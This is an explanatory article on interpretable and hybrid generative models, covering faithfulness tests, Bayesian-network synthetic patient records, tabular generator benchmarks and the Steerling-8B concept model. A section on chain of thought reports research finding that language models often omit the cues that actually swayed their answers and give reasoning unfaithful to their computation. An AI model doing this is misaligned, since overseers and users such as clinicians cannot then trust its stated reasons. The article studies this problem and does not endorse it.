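# Hybrid neuro-symbolic and probabilistic generative models: accuracy, transparency and the cost of simpler explanations

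## What transparency means for a generative model, and where its cost falls

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from data and samples from it to produce new text, images or records. The best-known kind, the large language model, is a neural network that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. It can have billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them why it produced a given sentence. A hybrid model combines a neural network with a part that people can read. The hybrid is usually called neuro-symbolic if that part consists of rules, logic or a knowledge base whose steps someone can write out and check. In other hybrids, the readable part is an explicit probability model. Developers hope to combine a network's fluency with an explanation of its output, but whether they can have both, and what they would have to give up, is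 disputed.

A language model might draft clinical notes for a doctor on a dialysis ward. One draft contains a statement that a patient's blood pressure fell during Tuesday's session and a recommendation to remove fluid more slowly next time. The doctor has to sign the note, so she needs the blood pressure reading and its time to check the statement. She also needs to know whether the recommendation comes from the hospital's protocol or from the model itself.

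Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) ask for much the same in *From principles to practice*. They want generated statements to carry links to sources and timestamps where feasible, and readers to be able to tell retrieved text from text the model composed. When information is missing, they think refusing to answer or asking for more may be safer than fluent completion, because a persuasive narrative can look clinically coherent even when its factual basis is incomplete. These are specifications rather than results. Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, where Liu and Chen work, has run a language-model assistant for dialysis rounds since April 2024, but the assistant has had no prospective clinical validation, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it has every control they list.

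Nothing on that list concerns what happens inside the network. A source link lets the doctor find out whether a sentence is true, but not why the model mentioned the blood pressure and left out, say, a new antibiotic.

### Two things called fidelity

Generative fidelity is how closely a model's output matches the real data or the facts. A generated clinical note should match the patient's chart, and a set of synthetic patient records should have the same mix of ages, diagnoses and treatments as real records. Explanation fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation can be unfaithful by giving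 reasons that played no part in the prediction or by omitting reasons that did.

Neither kind of fidelity guarantees the other. An account of how the model produced a note can be false even when the note is correct, and faithful even when the note is wrong.

Plausibility, a third property, is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability*, a student opinion essay from Santa Clara University, describes a case involving IBM's Watson for Oncology. The system recommended a drug to a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although the drug is meant only for cancers that have. It also cited a study showing that the drug works, which made the wrong recommendation look more convincing.

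An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still be unfaithful to how the model computes them. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, an analyst could fit a second model that reproduces many of one such model's predictions from race alone. Using the second model as an explanation would imply that the original predicts rearrest because a person is black, which is false because the original does not use race.

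So a test of faithfulness has to intervene on the model, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set out how. Suppose an explanation assigns each input a contribution to the score of the next word. It then implies a prediction of how far that score would move if someone removed the input. The tester removes it, runs the model again and compares. The explanation passes, for a chosen tolerance ξ, if

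|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

The second condition is that the model's training must have included the same kind of removal. Otherwise the test measures only how the model behaves on unfamiliar input. In the dialysis note, the tester would blank out Tuesday's reading and check whether the sentence about blood pressure changes, but the result would mean little if the training records had no blanks.

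A model can pass this test, and its numbers can be exactly right, while the labels on its internal variables mislead. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Researchers call this fault concept leakage.

### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Reading this reasoning would be simpler for the doctor, but it is also generated text, and Madsen and colleagues point out that nothing in standard training ties it to the computation that produced the answer.

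One way to check, described in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), is to insert a cue into the prompt that sways the answer and then look for any mention of it in the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), citing 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, reports that under 20 percent of models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning mention relying on the cue. Planted cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmark questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that contradict each other, with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length did better on these questions, though not perfectly.

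Another way is to delete steps. If the answer stays the same without a step, the step was not necessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this test to 16 models and finds that fewer than 18 percent of steps were necessary in general-purpose ones. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, 74 to 88 percent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent were on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions called MedQA.

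These numbers need careful interpretation, because a step can be redundant without being dishonest. Good arguments often make a point twice, and an exam question that depends on recalling one fact may not need a chain of steps. According to the survey of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and reasoning models tend to be more faithful than others. Newer models may do better still. But the doctor would need to know whether the reasoning on this note for this patient is faithful, and she can't learn that from an average over benchmark questions.

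### Ways of joining a network to something readable

Designers of hybrid models therefore look for an explanation that is more firmly connected to the output. Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, sort hybrid systems by whether each part mainly learns or mainly reasons. For studying the cost of transparency, it is more useful to sort them by where the readable part is in the system.

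- The generator itself can be readable. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a probability table that depends only on its parents in the graph. Anyone can look up the table for, say, kidney failure given age and diabetes, and the program samples new records from the same tables.
- A readable layer can sit inside the network. In a concept bottleneck the input first produces scores for concepts with human names, and the prediction passes through those scores. If the last step is linear, the output is a weighted sum of named concepts. A fixed list of concepts cannot carry everything that a generator needs, so designers of generative versions add a second channel without names, and the reader then sees only part of what went into the output.
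- The network can write a readable model, which conventional software then runs. LINC, one of the systems that Srinivasan and colleagues review, uses a language model to translate a problem into first-order logic and a theorem prover to look for the proof. The translation may instead be a probabilistic program: code that states how data could have arisen by chance, so that an algorithm can infer causes from observations. Every step after the translation is open to inspection. The translation is not.
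- Software can constrain the network while it writes. Constrained decoding restricts or re-ranks the next words so that the text obeys a rule. The rule might come from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and their relations, such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms.
- Software can check the finished output with a gate, which admits or rejects it as a whole. In the drug-design system of Srinivasan and colleagues, a symbolic learner works out a logical description of suitable molecules from as few as five known examples, a language model proposes new molecules to fit, and the program rejects any that violate the description. A chemist receives both the molecules and the description.
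- An analyst can add an explanation on top. A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody computes after training, for a model that nobody built to be explained.

These designs explain different things. A Bayesian network computes directly from its table, so reading the table shows how the model works. A gate's rule explains why a molecule passed, but not why the network proposed that molecule instead of the many others that would also have passed. A gate might be enough for the doctor if the rule is that every number in the note must appear in the chart. It would not help with the missing antibiotic unless someone had written a rule about omissions.

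### The dispute over accuracy

The usual view is that more readable models are less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." In 2016 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, illustrated the idea with a chart in which methods that were easier to explain were less accurate. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for readability, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where she finds that simple and complex classifiers often perform about the same.

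Her favourite example is a loan-default data set from the credit-scoring company FICO, which ran a competition in 2018 to explain black-box models. The organisers had not expected a readable model to compete. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compare seven kinds of model on the data set's 23 features. Test accuracy runs from 69.7 percent for a random forest to 73.8 percent for a two-layer additive model that people can read, and an eight-layer neural network reaches 72.2 percent. The gaps are mostly within the error bars, so the readable model matched the others but did not clearly beat them. A decision tree with seven leaves reaches about 72 percent.

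Rudin's explanation starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. If L(f) is the error of model f on the training data and f* is the best model available, the Rashomon set contains every f with

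L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

for some small θ. Now suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ of it. Place as many balls of radius δ as will fit inside the set without overlapping. Each ball holds at least one simple model, and since the balls do not overlap, these are all different models. The more balls fit, the more simple models there must be that are nearly as accurate as the best.

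When outcomes are partly random, as loan defaults are, complex models overfit, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well. This argument is good, and probably right for many clinical risk scores, but it assumes that outcomes are noisy and that simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones.

Both are doubtful for generators. Rudin (2025) limits the claim herself in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, where she counts vision and language among the problems with little noise and says that very complex networks dominate them. Text is arguably noisy, since a note can continue in many acceptable ways, but a generator has to reproduce that variation, while a classifier only has to pick the most likely label. A loan model turns 23 columns into one number and may ignore most of the structure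 in the data. A program that invents loan applicants must get the relations among all 23 columns right, and each relation that a simpler model drops causes an error in its output (for Bayesian networks there is an exact formula for the loss).

The assumption of closeness is also weak for generative models. Shallow trees approximate deep trees well enough, but Srinivasan and colleagues observe that symbolic descriptions are usually too coarse to capture very complex probability distributions. They therefore keep a neural network in their system.

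*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence of a trade-off between transparency and accuracy in language models. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. They then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. At equal overall performance, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. But when total model size was held fixed, adding more zeros made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger models reduced this trade-off but required more computation, and the paper describes its sparse models as extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the capabilities of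 the leading models. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

By contrast, Madsen and colleagues report that adding a concept layer reduces their language models' performance by a small amount that stays fixed as the models grow. They work for Guide Labs, which developed the models and produced the figures. The two results are compatible, because sparse weights aim to make the whole computation legible, while a concept layer exposes only one stage of it. The loss in performance probably depends on how much of the model a designer wants people to be able to read.

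The Rashomon effect also limits what an explanation can tell us. On the FICO data, logistic regression and the additive model are about equally accurate, but scrambling one variable, the share of revolving credit in use, raises the loss of logistic regression by 23 percent and does not raise that of the additive model. A faithful explanation of either model describes how that model makes predictions, but not necessarily why people default.

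### Where the cost can fall

Transparency can make a generative model's output worse, so that the text reads less well, the diagnosis is wrong more often, or the synthetic patients resemble real ones less. This is the most familiar drawback, but not the only one. Sparse weights lower output quality unless the developer uses more computation.

A second is coverage, the share of cases in which a system answers instead of refusing, or keeps a record instead of rejecting it. A gate can improve the quality of what passes just by letting less through, so the accuracy of a system with a gate means little without its rejection rate. Rejection can also become very slow when acceptable outputs are rare, and Srinivasan and colleagues mention that there may be up to 10^60 small molecules to choose from. On the dialysis ward, software that withheld every draft with an unsourced sentence would leave the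 doctor to write those notes herself, probably for the unusual patients.

The loss can also be in the explanation's fidelity to the model. A post-hoc explanation does not change the generator, so the generator's quality and coverage stay the same. Rudin argues that some loss of fidelity is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model. For short explanations of complex models, there is a proof. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

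Transparency also requires people to write the rules, label the concepts, keep the ontology current and decide what counts as readable in the field. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points, before an algorithm helped him. She thinks this effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, but concedes that many organisations have nobody with the training. The doctor's time counts too, because she has to open the link to Tuesday's blood pressure for it to be useful.

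## Synthetic patient records from Bayesian networks

Developers of medical software need patient records to train and test it, but privacy law keeps most real records out of their reach. Synthetic records, which a program generates after learning from real ones, are one alternative. Bayesian networks are among the older methods for generating them and probably the easiest to read. A network's graph and tables are the entire generator, so they explain it faithfully, but the quality of the records it produces is uncertain.

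### Learning a network and drawing a patient from it

Suppose a clinic records whether each patient is over 60, whether they smoke and whether they have lung disease. A learning program first picks a graph, in this case one with arrows from age to smoking and from both age and smoking to lung disease. It then fills in a probability table for each variable by counting patients. In this made-up clinic, 40 percent of patients are over 60, and 10 percent of those over 60 smoke, compared with 20 percent of the younger patients. The table for lung disease has a row for every combination of its two parents, age and smoking.

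| Age | Smokes | Chance of lung disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 or under | no | 1% |
| 60 or under | yes | 5% |
| Over 60 | no | 5% |
| Over 60 | yes | 25% |

To invent a patient, the program follows the arrows. It draws an age group, then draws smoking from the row for that age group, then draws lung disease from the row that matches both. For any number of variables the rule is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

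A user who wants only patients over 60 can fix the age before the drawing starts. Fixing a variable at the end of the arrows, such as lung disease, takes longer. The simplest method is to draw whole patient records and discard those without lung disease. Since 3.9 percent of patients in this clinic have it, the program draws about 26 records for each one it keeps.

A network with three yes-or-no variables and every possible arrow needs seven probabilities, the same number as a list of all eight combinations. For 23 such variables, a full list needs 8,388,607 probabilities, while a graph that allows each variable at most two parents needs no more than 92. A person can read 92 numbers, but the two-parent limit leaves out most of the possible arrows.

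### What a missing arrow costs

The simplest graph that connects all the variables is a tree, in which every variable except the first has exactly one parent. Chow and Liu worked out the exact loss for trees in 1968. Here p is the true distribution and q is the tree's, and the tree's probability tables are assumed to be correct. The usual measure of the gap between p and q is the divergence, the average of log₂[p(x)/q(x)] over real records, in bits per record. It is zero if the two distributions match.

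Because q is a product of table entries, its logarithm is a sum. The average of −log₂ q(x) is therefore the sum of the conditional entropies H(Xᵢ | parent of Xᵢ), where entropy is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. The average of log₂ p(x) is minus the joint entropy of all the variables. Knowing the parent reduces the uncertainty about a variable by their mutual information I, so H(Xᵢ | parent) = H(Xᵢ) − I(Xᵢ; parent). Putting these together gives

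D(p‖q) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ),

where the last sum runs over the tree's edges. Only that sum depends on the choice of tree. To find the best tree, a program computes the mutual information of every pair and adds edges from the largest down, skipping any that would close a loop.

In the made-up clinic, the mutual information is 0.014 bits between age and smoking, 0.012 between age and lung disease, and 0.011 between smoking and lung disease. The best tree keeps the first two edges and drops the arrow from smoking to lung disease. The loss is only 0.016 bits per record, but in records drawn from this tree, 7 percent of older smokers have lung disease instead of 25 percent. Because smokers are younger on average, these records also give them a lower rate of lung disease than non-smokers, 3.1 percent against 4.0. In the clinic, the rates are 10 and 2.7 percent. Divergence is an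 average over all patients, so it can hide a large error about a small group, but a doctor who looked at the graph would notice the missing arrow immediately.

A second example shows a loss that no tree can avoid. Two variables are independent tosses of a fair coin, and a third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (their exclusive-or). Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits, but the joint entropy is 2 bits because the two coins determine the third variable. Any two of the three are independent, so every edge has a mutual information of zero. Every tree therefore loses 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 bit, and half of the records it generates break the exclusive-or rule.

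Giving the third variable both coins as parents solves this. For networks in general, the last term of the formula becomes the mutual information between each variable and all its parents taken together, and here that recovers the missing bit with a table of four rows. A program that adds one arrow at a time may miss this structure, because the first arrow brings no improvement by itself and the program may never test the second. Exact exclusive-or relations are probably rare in medicine, but milder versions occur, such as two drugs that are safe separately and dangerous together.

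Adding more arrows doesn't always help either. The formula relies on the tables being correct, and each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a table, which leaves fewer patients to estimate each row from.

### Records from British general practice

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD) supplies researchers with anonymised records from British general practices. In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) learned Bayesian networks from a CPRD extract covering 122,328 patients. The extract contained 23 variables that doctors use to predict heart attacks and strokes. The researchers chose Bayesian networks so that people could see any biases in the data before copying them into synthetic patients.

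The researchers could check the graph against medical knowledge. Most of the firm arrows were familiar, such as those linking steroids to lupus, atrial fibrillation to stroke, and age to type 2 diabetes. They were surprised that the graph connected a patient's region to erectile dysfunction, and that it had no clear link between systolic blood pressure and treatment for blood pressure. The second finding matters for testing software that decides who needs such treatment, because the synthetic patients may be treated for reasons unrelated to their blood pressure. An expert can see this gap in the graph and add the arrow, whereas a user of a neural generator would have had to think of testing for it.

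Missing data made the graph harder to read. Cholesterol ratio was absent for 88 percent of patients, and deleting every incomplete record greatly changed the age distribution. Tucker and colleagues therefore tried adding hidden variables to account for what the practices had not measured, and an algorithm found six. One has arrows to stroke, kidney disease, type 2 diabetes, cholesterol ratio and blood pressure variability. A doctor might guess that it represents something like general vascular health, but the variable has no label and the guess could be wrong.

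Individually, the synthetic variables matched the real ones well, and chi-squared tests found no significant difference for any of the 18 categorical variables. The researchers then tested combinations of variables in ten comparisons of 1,000 real with 1,000 synthetic records. On average, they found no significant difference for 75 percent of the 253 pairs, 67 percent of the 1,771 triples and 59 percent of the 8,855 quadruples. Two samples of real patients should pass about 95 percent of such tests at the 5 percent level.

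Tucker and colleagues suggest that the simplified structure may explain why larger combinations of variables match less often. This would fit the formula, but a few badly matched variables could also produce the decline. If three of the 23 variables matched badly and everything else matched perfectly, the combinations without those three would make up 75 percent of pairs, 64 percent of triples and 55 percent of quadruples, which is close to what the researchers found. In the single-variable tests on 1,000 records, only age, body mass index and cholesterol ratio had p-values below 0.05. The decline may therefore owe as much to poor modelling of these three variables as to arrows missing from the network.

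The researchers also trained programs to predict stroke, and the accuracy curves from synthetic and real data had similar shapes, which is reassuring for developers of similar programs. However, the three methods (stepwise regression, linear discriminant analysis and a Bayesian generalised linear model) normally add up the effects of separate variables, so their results would hardly change if the synthetic data lacked an interaction between two variables.

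The dataset is meant to let companies and researchers develop and validate prediction software without handling real patients' records. CPRD made it available on request, under a data-sharing agreement. Tucker and colleagues want further work on hidden biases and simulated privacy attacks before anyone releases such data without access controls.

### Comparisons with deep generators

The early alternative to Bayesian networks was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network invents records and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Kaur, Sobiesk and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Bayesian networks to generate synthetic health data*, compared Bayesian networks with medBGAN, a GAN for health records that succeeded medGAN. They report that Bayesian networks were notably better at capturing rare variables and preserving association rules, which state that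 patients with one condition tend to have another. They also list transparency and lower computing needs as advantages. But GANs have since become a weak baseline, and the stronger test is against diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible record remains.

Scassola, Ponsford and colleagues (2026) began *A Sobering Look at Tabular Data Generation via Probabilistic Circuits* by asking whether the usual measures distinguish good synthetic tables from bad ones. They tested a generator that draws each column independently and so reproduces no relations between columns. On a table of diabetes records, it scored 0.969 out of 1 on a common measure of the relations between pairs of columns. TabDiff, a leading diffusion model, got the same score.

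A second common measure uses a classifier trained to separate real from synthetic rows. The score is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it separates them perfectly. The independent generator scored 1 on the diabetes table when the classifier was logistic regression. As in the coin example, each synthetic column has the right distribution, and logistic regression adds up the columns separately, so it can't tell the real rows from the synthetic ones. When Scassola and colleagues switched to XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, the independent generator's score fell to 0.05, so a hospital that relied on the older measures could have accepted useless records.

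Their own generator, TabPC, is a probabilistic circuit, which can be understood as an extension of the independent generator. A mixture model holds several independent generators and picks one at random for each record. Four independent generators reproduce the coin example exactly, one for each combination that can occur. A circuit nests such mixtures inside one another, and TabPC uses a Chow-Liu tree to decide which columns to combine first. The circuit still gives exact probabilities, and it can complete a partly filled record without retraining, whichever columns are missing.

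Scassola and colleagues compared it with other generators on seven public tables of 12,330 to 101,766 rows. The scores below come from the XGBoost test and are averaged over five runs. GReaT, from 2023, uses a language model.

| Table | TabPC (circuit) | TabDiff (diffusion) | GReaT (language model) | Independent columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.86 | 0.84 | no score | 0.02 |
| Beijing | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
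| Default | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.79 | 0.56 | no score | 0.05 |
| Magic | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| News | 0.13 | 0.03 | no score | 0.00 |
| Shoppers | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The circuit beat TabDiff on five tables and lost clearly on two. On the diabetes table, the only medical one, it trained in about four minutes, while TabDiff took nearly nine hours. GReaT failed to train on that table, and on some others it generated categories that do not exist in the data. GReaT is old for a language model system, so its results are little evidence of what a current one could do.

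The circuit's success depends on careful preparation of the data. In a separate comparison on the Adult table, the score was 0.89 with two preparation steps and 0.01 without them. The steps reshape the numerical columns and set aside values that occur unusually often. The circuit is also much harder to read than a Bayesian network. TabPC has between 512 and 4,096 units per layer and sometimes ten times as many parameters as competing neural models. Each unit computes a proper probability, and a person can still look at the tree that fixed the layout, but the thousands of hidden states have no names. Scassola and colleagues added hidden variables to recover the accuracy that a plain tree loses, but in doing so they lost most of the tree's readability.

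d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, tested a circuit of similar design on 29 tables and found that its rank depends on the amount of data. Their generation score combines three measures and sets independent columns at 0 and real data at 1. On the five larger tables the circuit reached 0.87, against 0.86 for two diffusion models. With longer training, and about five times the computation of the largest circuit, TabDiff overtook it at 0.90. On 24 tables of at most 2,000 rows, the circuit managed only 0.68, and TabICL reached 0.93.

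TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a transformer that its developers train once on a huge number of artificial tables. It reads a new table as context and generates rows one column at a time. Because TabICL has already learned from other tables, the simpler model does not do better when data are scarce, though it would if both started from nothing. This puts readable generators at a disadvantage in medicine, where registries of rare diseases are often small.

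Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* that TabPFN, another foundation model, makes errors when it generates columns in an order that conflicts with cause and effect. They add causal structure to address this. A doctor could check which variables influence which in such a generator, as in a Bayesian network, although a transformer would still supply the probabilities.

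Neither of the two large benchmarks includes a plain Bayesian network, but *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) includes one among seven generators for medical tables, alongside GReaT and a diffusion model. A plain tree-structured network would probably score below the circuits, since a circuit of this type can reproduce a tree and then add to it. It is hard to say how much lower it would score, which is what a hospital choosing a fully readable generator would most want to know.

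### Rare patients and privacy

Rare combinations of conditions are difficult for any generator, but in a Bayesian network the reason is at least visible. In an extract of 122,328 patients, about 12 will have a combination that affects one person in 10,000. If three of them have had a stroke, the estimated stroke risk in the network's probability table is 25 percent, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A program that samples from the table will repeat any error in this estimate in every dataset it produces. Leaving out some of the parent variables makes the estimate steadier, but it gives these patients the stroke risk of a larger and perhaps quite different group.

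The same rows create a privacy problem. If a row is based on one patient, its probabilities are all 0 or 1, and anyone who recognises the patient from the combination can read off the diagnosis. Publishing the whole network would therefore expose the people who are easiest to identify. A hospital could release only sampled records and keep the tables private, but outsiders would then lose the explanation the tables provide. It could also add random noise, as the PrivBayes system does with its Bayesian networks. Enough noise to hide one patient can heavily distort a row based on 12 patients, though it hardly affects a row based on thousands.

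Tucker and colleagues compared their synthetic records with real ones and found that 0.8 to 1.6 percent were identical to a real record, depending on the sample size. Some of these matches are probably harmless, because healthy people with few entries look alike. The 13 to 53 records per sample that each resembled a single unusual patient are more worrying. CPRD could remove them before release, but this would reduce the data's coverage of rare patients, and Tucker and colleagues point out that it can discard data that might help such patients in future.

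Privacy checks based on distance may not be enough. Scassola and colleagues report a widely used one, the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real record, but give it little weight because other researchers have called it "flawed by design". A Bayesian network with many arrows, trained on few patients, can memorise individuals much as a neural network can, so a readable model can still compromise privacy.

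### Notes, images and very large networks

A Bayesian network needs a fixed list of variables, which a clinical note does not have. Generators of clinical text therefore use language models, sometimes with an ontology to check the result. The CPRD data contain coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but no free text, so the synthetic patients have no notes either. Scassola and colleagues note that even circuits that assign high probabilities to real images can generate poor ones. On tables, however, a circuit that assigns higher probability to unseen records also produces more convincing synthetic ones.

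The CPRD network describes each patient at a single point in time. Tucker and colleagues plan to extend it by repeating the variables for each period, which would make the network grow quickly. With 23 variables and ten years of annual records, it would have 230 nodes.

Whether a person can still read such a network depends on what they want to know. If every variable is yes-or-no and has at most three parents, 230 nodes need at most 1,840 probabilities and fewer than 700 arrows. A doctor who wonders why so many of the synthetic patients have kidney disease can look up one table of at most eight rows, as easily as in a small network. Following an influence across the whole graph is harder, because it can travel along many paths.

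Variables with many values make the tables even longer. One column in the diabetes table has 716 categories, so a ten-valued variable with that column as its only parent needs a table of 7,160 entries. Designers can merge categories to shorten the table, but they then have to decide which distinctions to leave out of the synthetic records.

Readers can also misunderstand a small graph. In the clinic example, reversing the arrow between age and smoking and recalculating the two tables gives exactly the same distribution of patients, even though smoking does not affect age. An arrow shows how the program samples and need not represent a cause. Tucker and colleagues learned their networks from repeated samples of the data, and some arrows appeared in only some of the networks, so a doctor who saw a single network might mistake a chance result of sampling for a finding. One way to keep a network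 small enough to check arrow by arrow is to write a new one for each patient, with only the variables the case needs.

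## Steerling-8B: a language model that predicts through named concepts

For free text such as clinical notes, developers can make part of a language model readable rather than the whole model. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters with a layer of named concepts just before the output. The company claims that such a layer reduces performance by only a small, fixed amount, but its evidence comes mainly from experiments with much smaller models.

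### Concept bottlenecks before Steerling

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. For example, a program that grades arthritis from knee X-rays could first score each image for concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, then calculate the grade from those scores alone. Training the program requires labels for both the concepts and the grade, but a doctor who sees that it has missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new grade.

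Nobody could draw the X-ray from those two scores, so generators need a second channel without named concepts. Ismail and colleagues added one in 2024 and trained it with a penalty for repeating information already in the named concepts.

Ismail later led the design of Steerling's architecture. According to Madsen and colleagues' technical report on Steerling, researchers have also built concept bottlenecks for protein sequences and single-cell data. Proteins suit the method because software can calculate many of their properties, such as charge, directly from the sequence, so accurate labels take almost no effort to produce. Text is harder to label. Earlier concept sets for language models covered narrow tasks such as sorting news stories, with concepts from ChatGPT. In 2025, researchers also found more efficient ways to add a concept layer to an already trained image generator.

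### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs needed concepts for text on any subject, so it had language models produce them. A 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model scored the groups for coherence, the researchers dropped about 17,000, and the model named the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding about 120 labels for tone and other attributes, the researchers had 33,732 concepts, of which about 2,700 (8 percent) concern medicine. A smaller model then labeled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

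The resulting labels are noisy. When the Mistral model rated the smaller model's labels on new passages, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 means a moderate one.

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the concepts make sense to people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. In 55 percent of their ratings they recognised a concept in the words, and in 17 percent they found the words incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The Mistral model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names by other annotators, so they are probably as good as people would have chosen. But the annotators compared the names with word lists, not with passages, so the study did not measure how often a good name is attached to the wrong passage.

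### How one word gets its score

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling, a diffusion language model, starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning wherever it is most confident. It is therefore trained on text with blanks, which a test of faithfulness also requires.

For each blank, the main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. An ordinary language model passes h straight to a linear output layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word). Steerling first splits h into three lists of the same length:

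h = k + u + r.

The first, k, comes from the named concepts. Each concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers, and a small network estimates how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. k is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its concept's activity. The second, u, is calculated the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The residual, r, is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to one token.

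Because the output layer is linear, the score of a token y with output weights w is exactly

score(y) = w·k + w·u + w·r.

Suppose the model is drafting the dialysis note and has to choose the verb in a sentence about Tuesday's blood pressure. The contributions in this made-up example are as follows.

| Word | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fell | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
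| rose | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 7.5 |

The 3 points from named concepts might break down into 2 from "low blood pressure" and 1 from "dialysis". The concept share of a word is the fraction of its score that does not come from the residual, calculated with absolute values because some contributions may be negative. For "fell", it is (3 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 1) = 7/8.

Steerling's average share on held-out text is 0.876, almost the same as in the example. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives an earlier measurement of just over 0.84. Both figures include the unnamed concepts. In the example, named concepts supply only 3 of the 8 points, and a word with contributions of 0, 7 and 1 would have the same share even though named concepts contributed nothing. Someone can study an unnamed concept after training and name it, but that is a post-hoc explanation, and the name may be plausible but wrong.

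A high share also doesn't mean that the concepts decided the outcome. Without the residual, "rose" would win by 7.5 to 7. The residual reverses the order, and the model writes "fell". A doctor who read only the concepts behind "fell" would see seven-eighths of its score explained but not know why the model chose it over "rose".

The three parts add up to h whatever k and u contain, because r is defined as the remainder. One could split the hidden state of any ordinary language model just as exactly with random vectors. Madsen and colleagues warn that the decomposition is exact but empty if the model relies mostly on the residual. Its value depends on how small training can make the residual and how well each concept matches its name.

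If training succeeds, the sum, unlike a source link or a gate, applies to every token in the vocabulary, including those the model did not write. When a note leaves out a new antibiotic, the doctor could look up the drug's score at a point where it might have appeared and see which concepts raised or lowered it.

### Keeping a concept tied to its name

During training, the model pays a penalty when its concepts disagree with the labels. Each label covers a whole passage and does not say which words express the concept. The program therefore combines the activities k₁, k₂, … of one concept at the blanks in a passage into a single probability,

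1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…,

and compares that with the label. Two blanks with an activity of 0.5 give 0.75. The penalty is low if the concept is active anywhere in the passage, so it can be active at the wrong word. Two more penalties train the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss and to avoid overlapping with them.

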